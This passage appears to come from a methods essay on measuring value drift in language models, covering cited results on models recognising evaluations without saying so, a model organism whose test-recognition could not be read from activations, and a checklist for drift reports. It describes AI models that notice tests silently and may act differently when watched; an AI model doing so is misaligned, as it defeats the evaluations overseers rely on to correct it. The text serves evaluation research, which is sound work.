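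Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, but mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%. Reading a model's activations doesn't yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and none of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the activations.

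Kaplan had two judges rate how test-like the items looked, and the average was 6 out of 7. The more test-like self-interest items drifted about as much as the others, but with ratings that high, there may have been too little variation to find a relationship. Kaplan also counted mentions of testing in Qwen's reasoning. They appeared on 11% to 15% of prompts for the original model and the medical versions. They appeared on 75% when the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful advice, yet that condition produced no drift. This is some evidence that test recognition didn't create the results. But Kaplan chose the word list for the count after seeing the data, had no real user questions for comparison, and didn't test a model that hides drift on purpose.

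### What a drift report should state

Singh proposes that any claim of equivalence should state a tolerance, a paired test at that tolerance, the number of items that changed, the sample size required and the results for each item. A report on value drift needs more than that, because the reader also has to judge the items, the judge and the model's settings:

- The two versions compared, why one of them is the reference, and the date, server software and returned model name for each set of answers.
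- The value dimensions, the number of items, rewordings and samples for each, and which answers count as aligned.
- The judge, its instructions, and its error rates on answers that people have labelled.
- Whether reasoning was on or off, how the developer switched it off, how many tokens it could use, and what happened to unfinished answers.
- The results of a null comparison under the same conditions.
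- The number of tests, the correction for them, any early looks at the data, and which of these decisions came before the results.
- The estimated drift in each dimension with its interval, and how many items got worse and how many got better.
- The tolerance, the reason for it, and the minimum detectable drift.
- For every dimension without an alarm, the bound on undetected drift.
- After an alarm, which checks the developer made and what the fresh items showed.
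- How test-like the items are, and which kinds of real use they leave out.
- Where to find the score for every item, and the answers themselves if the developer can release them.
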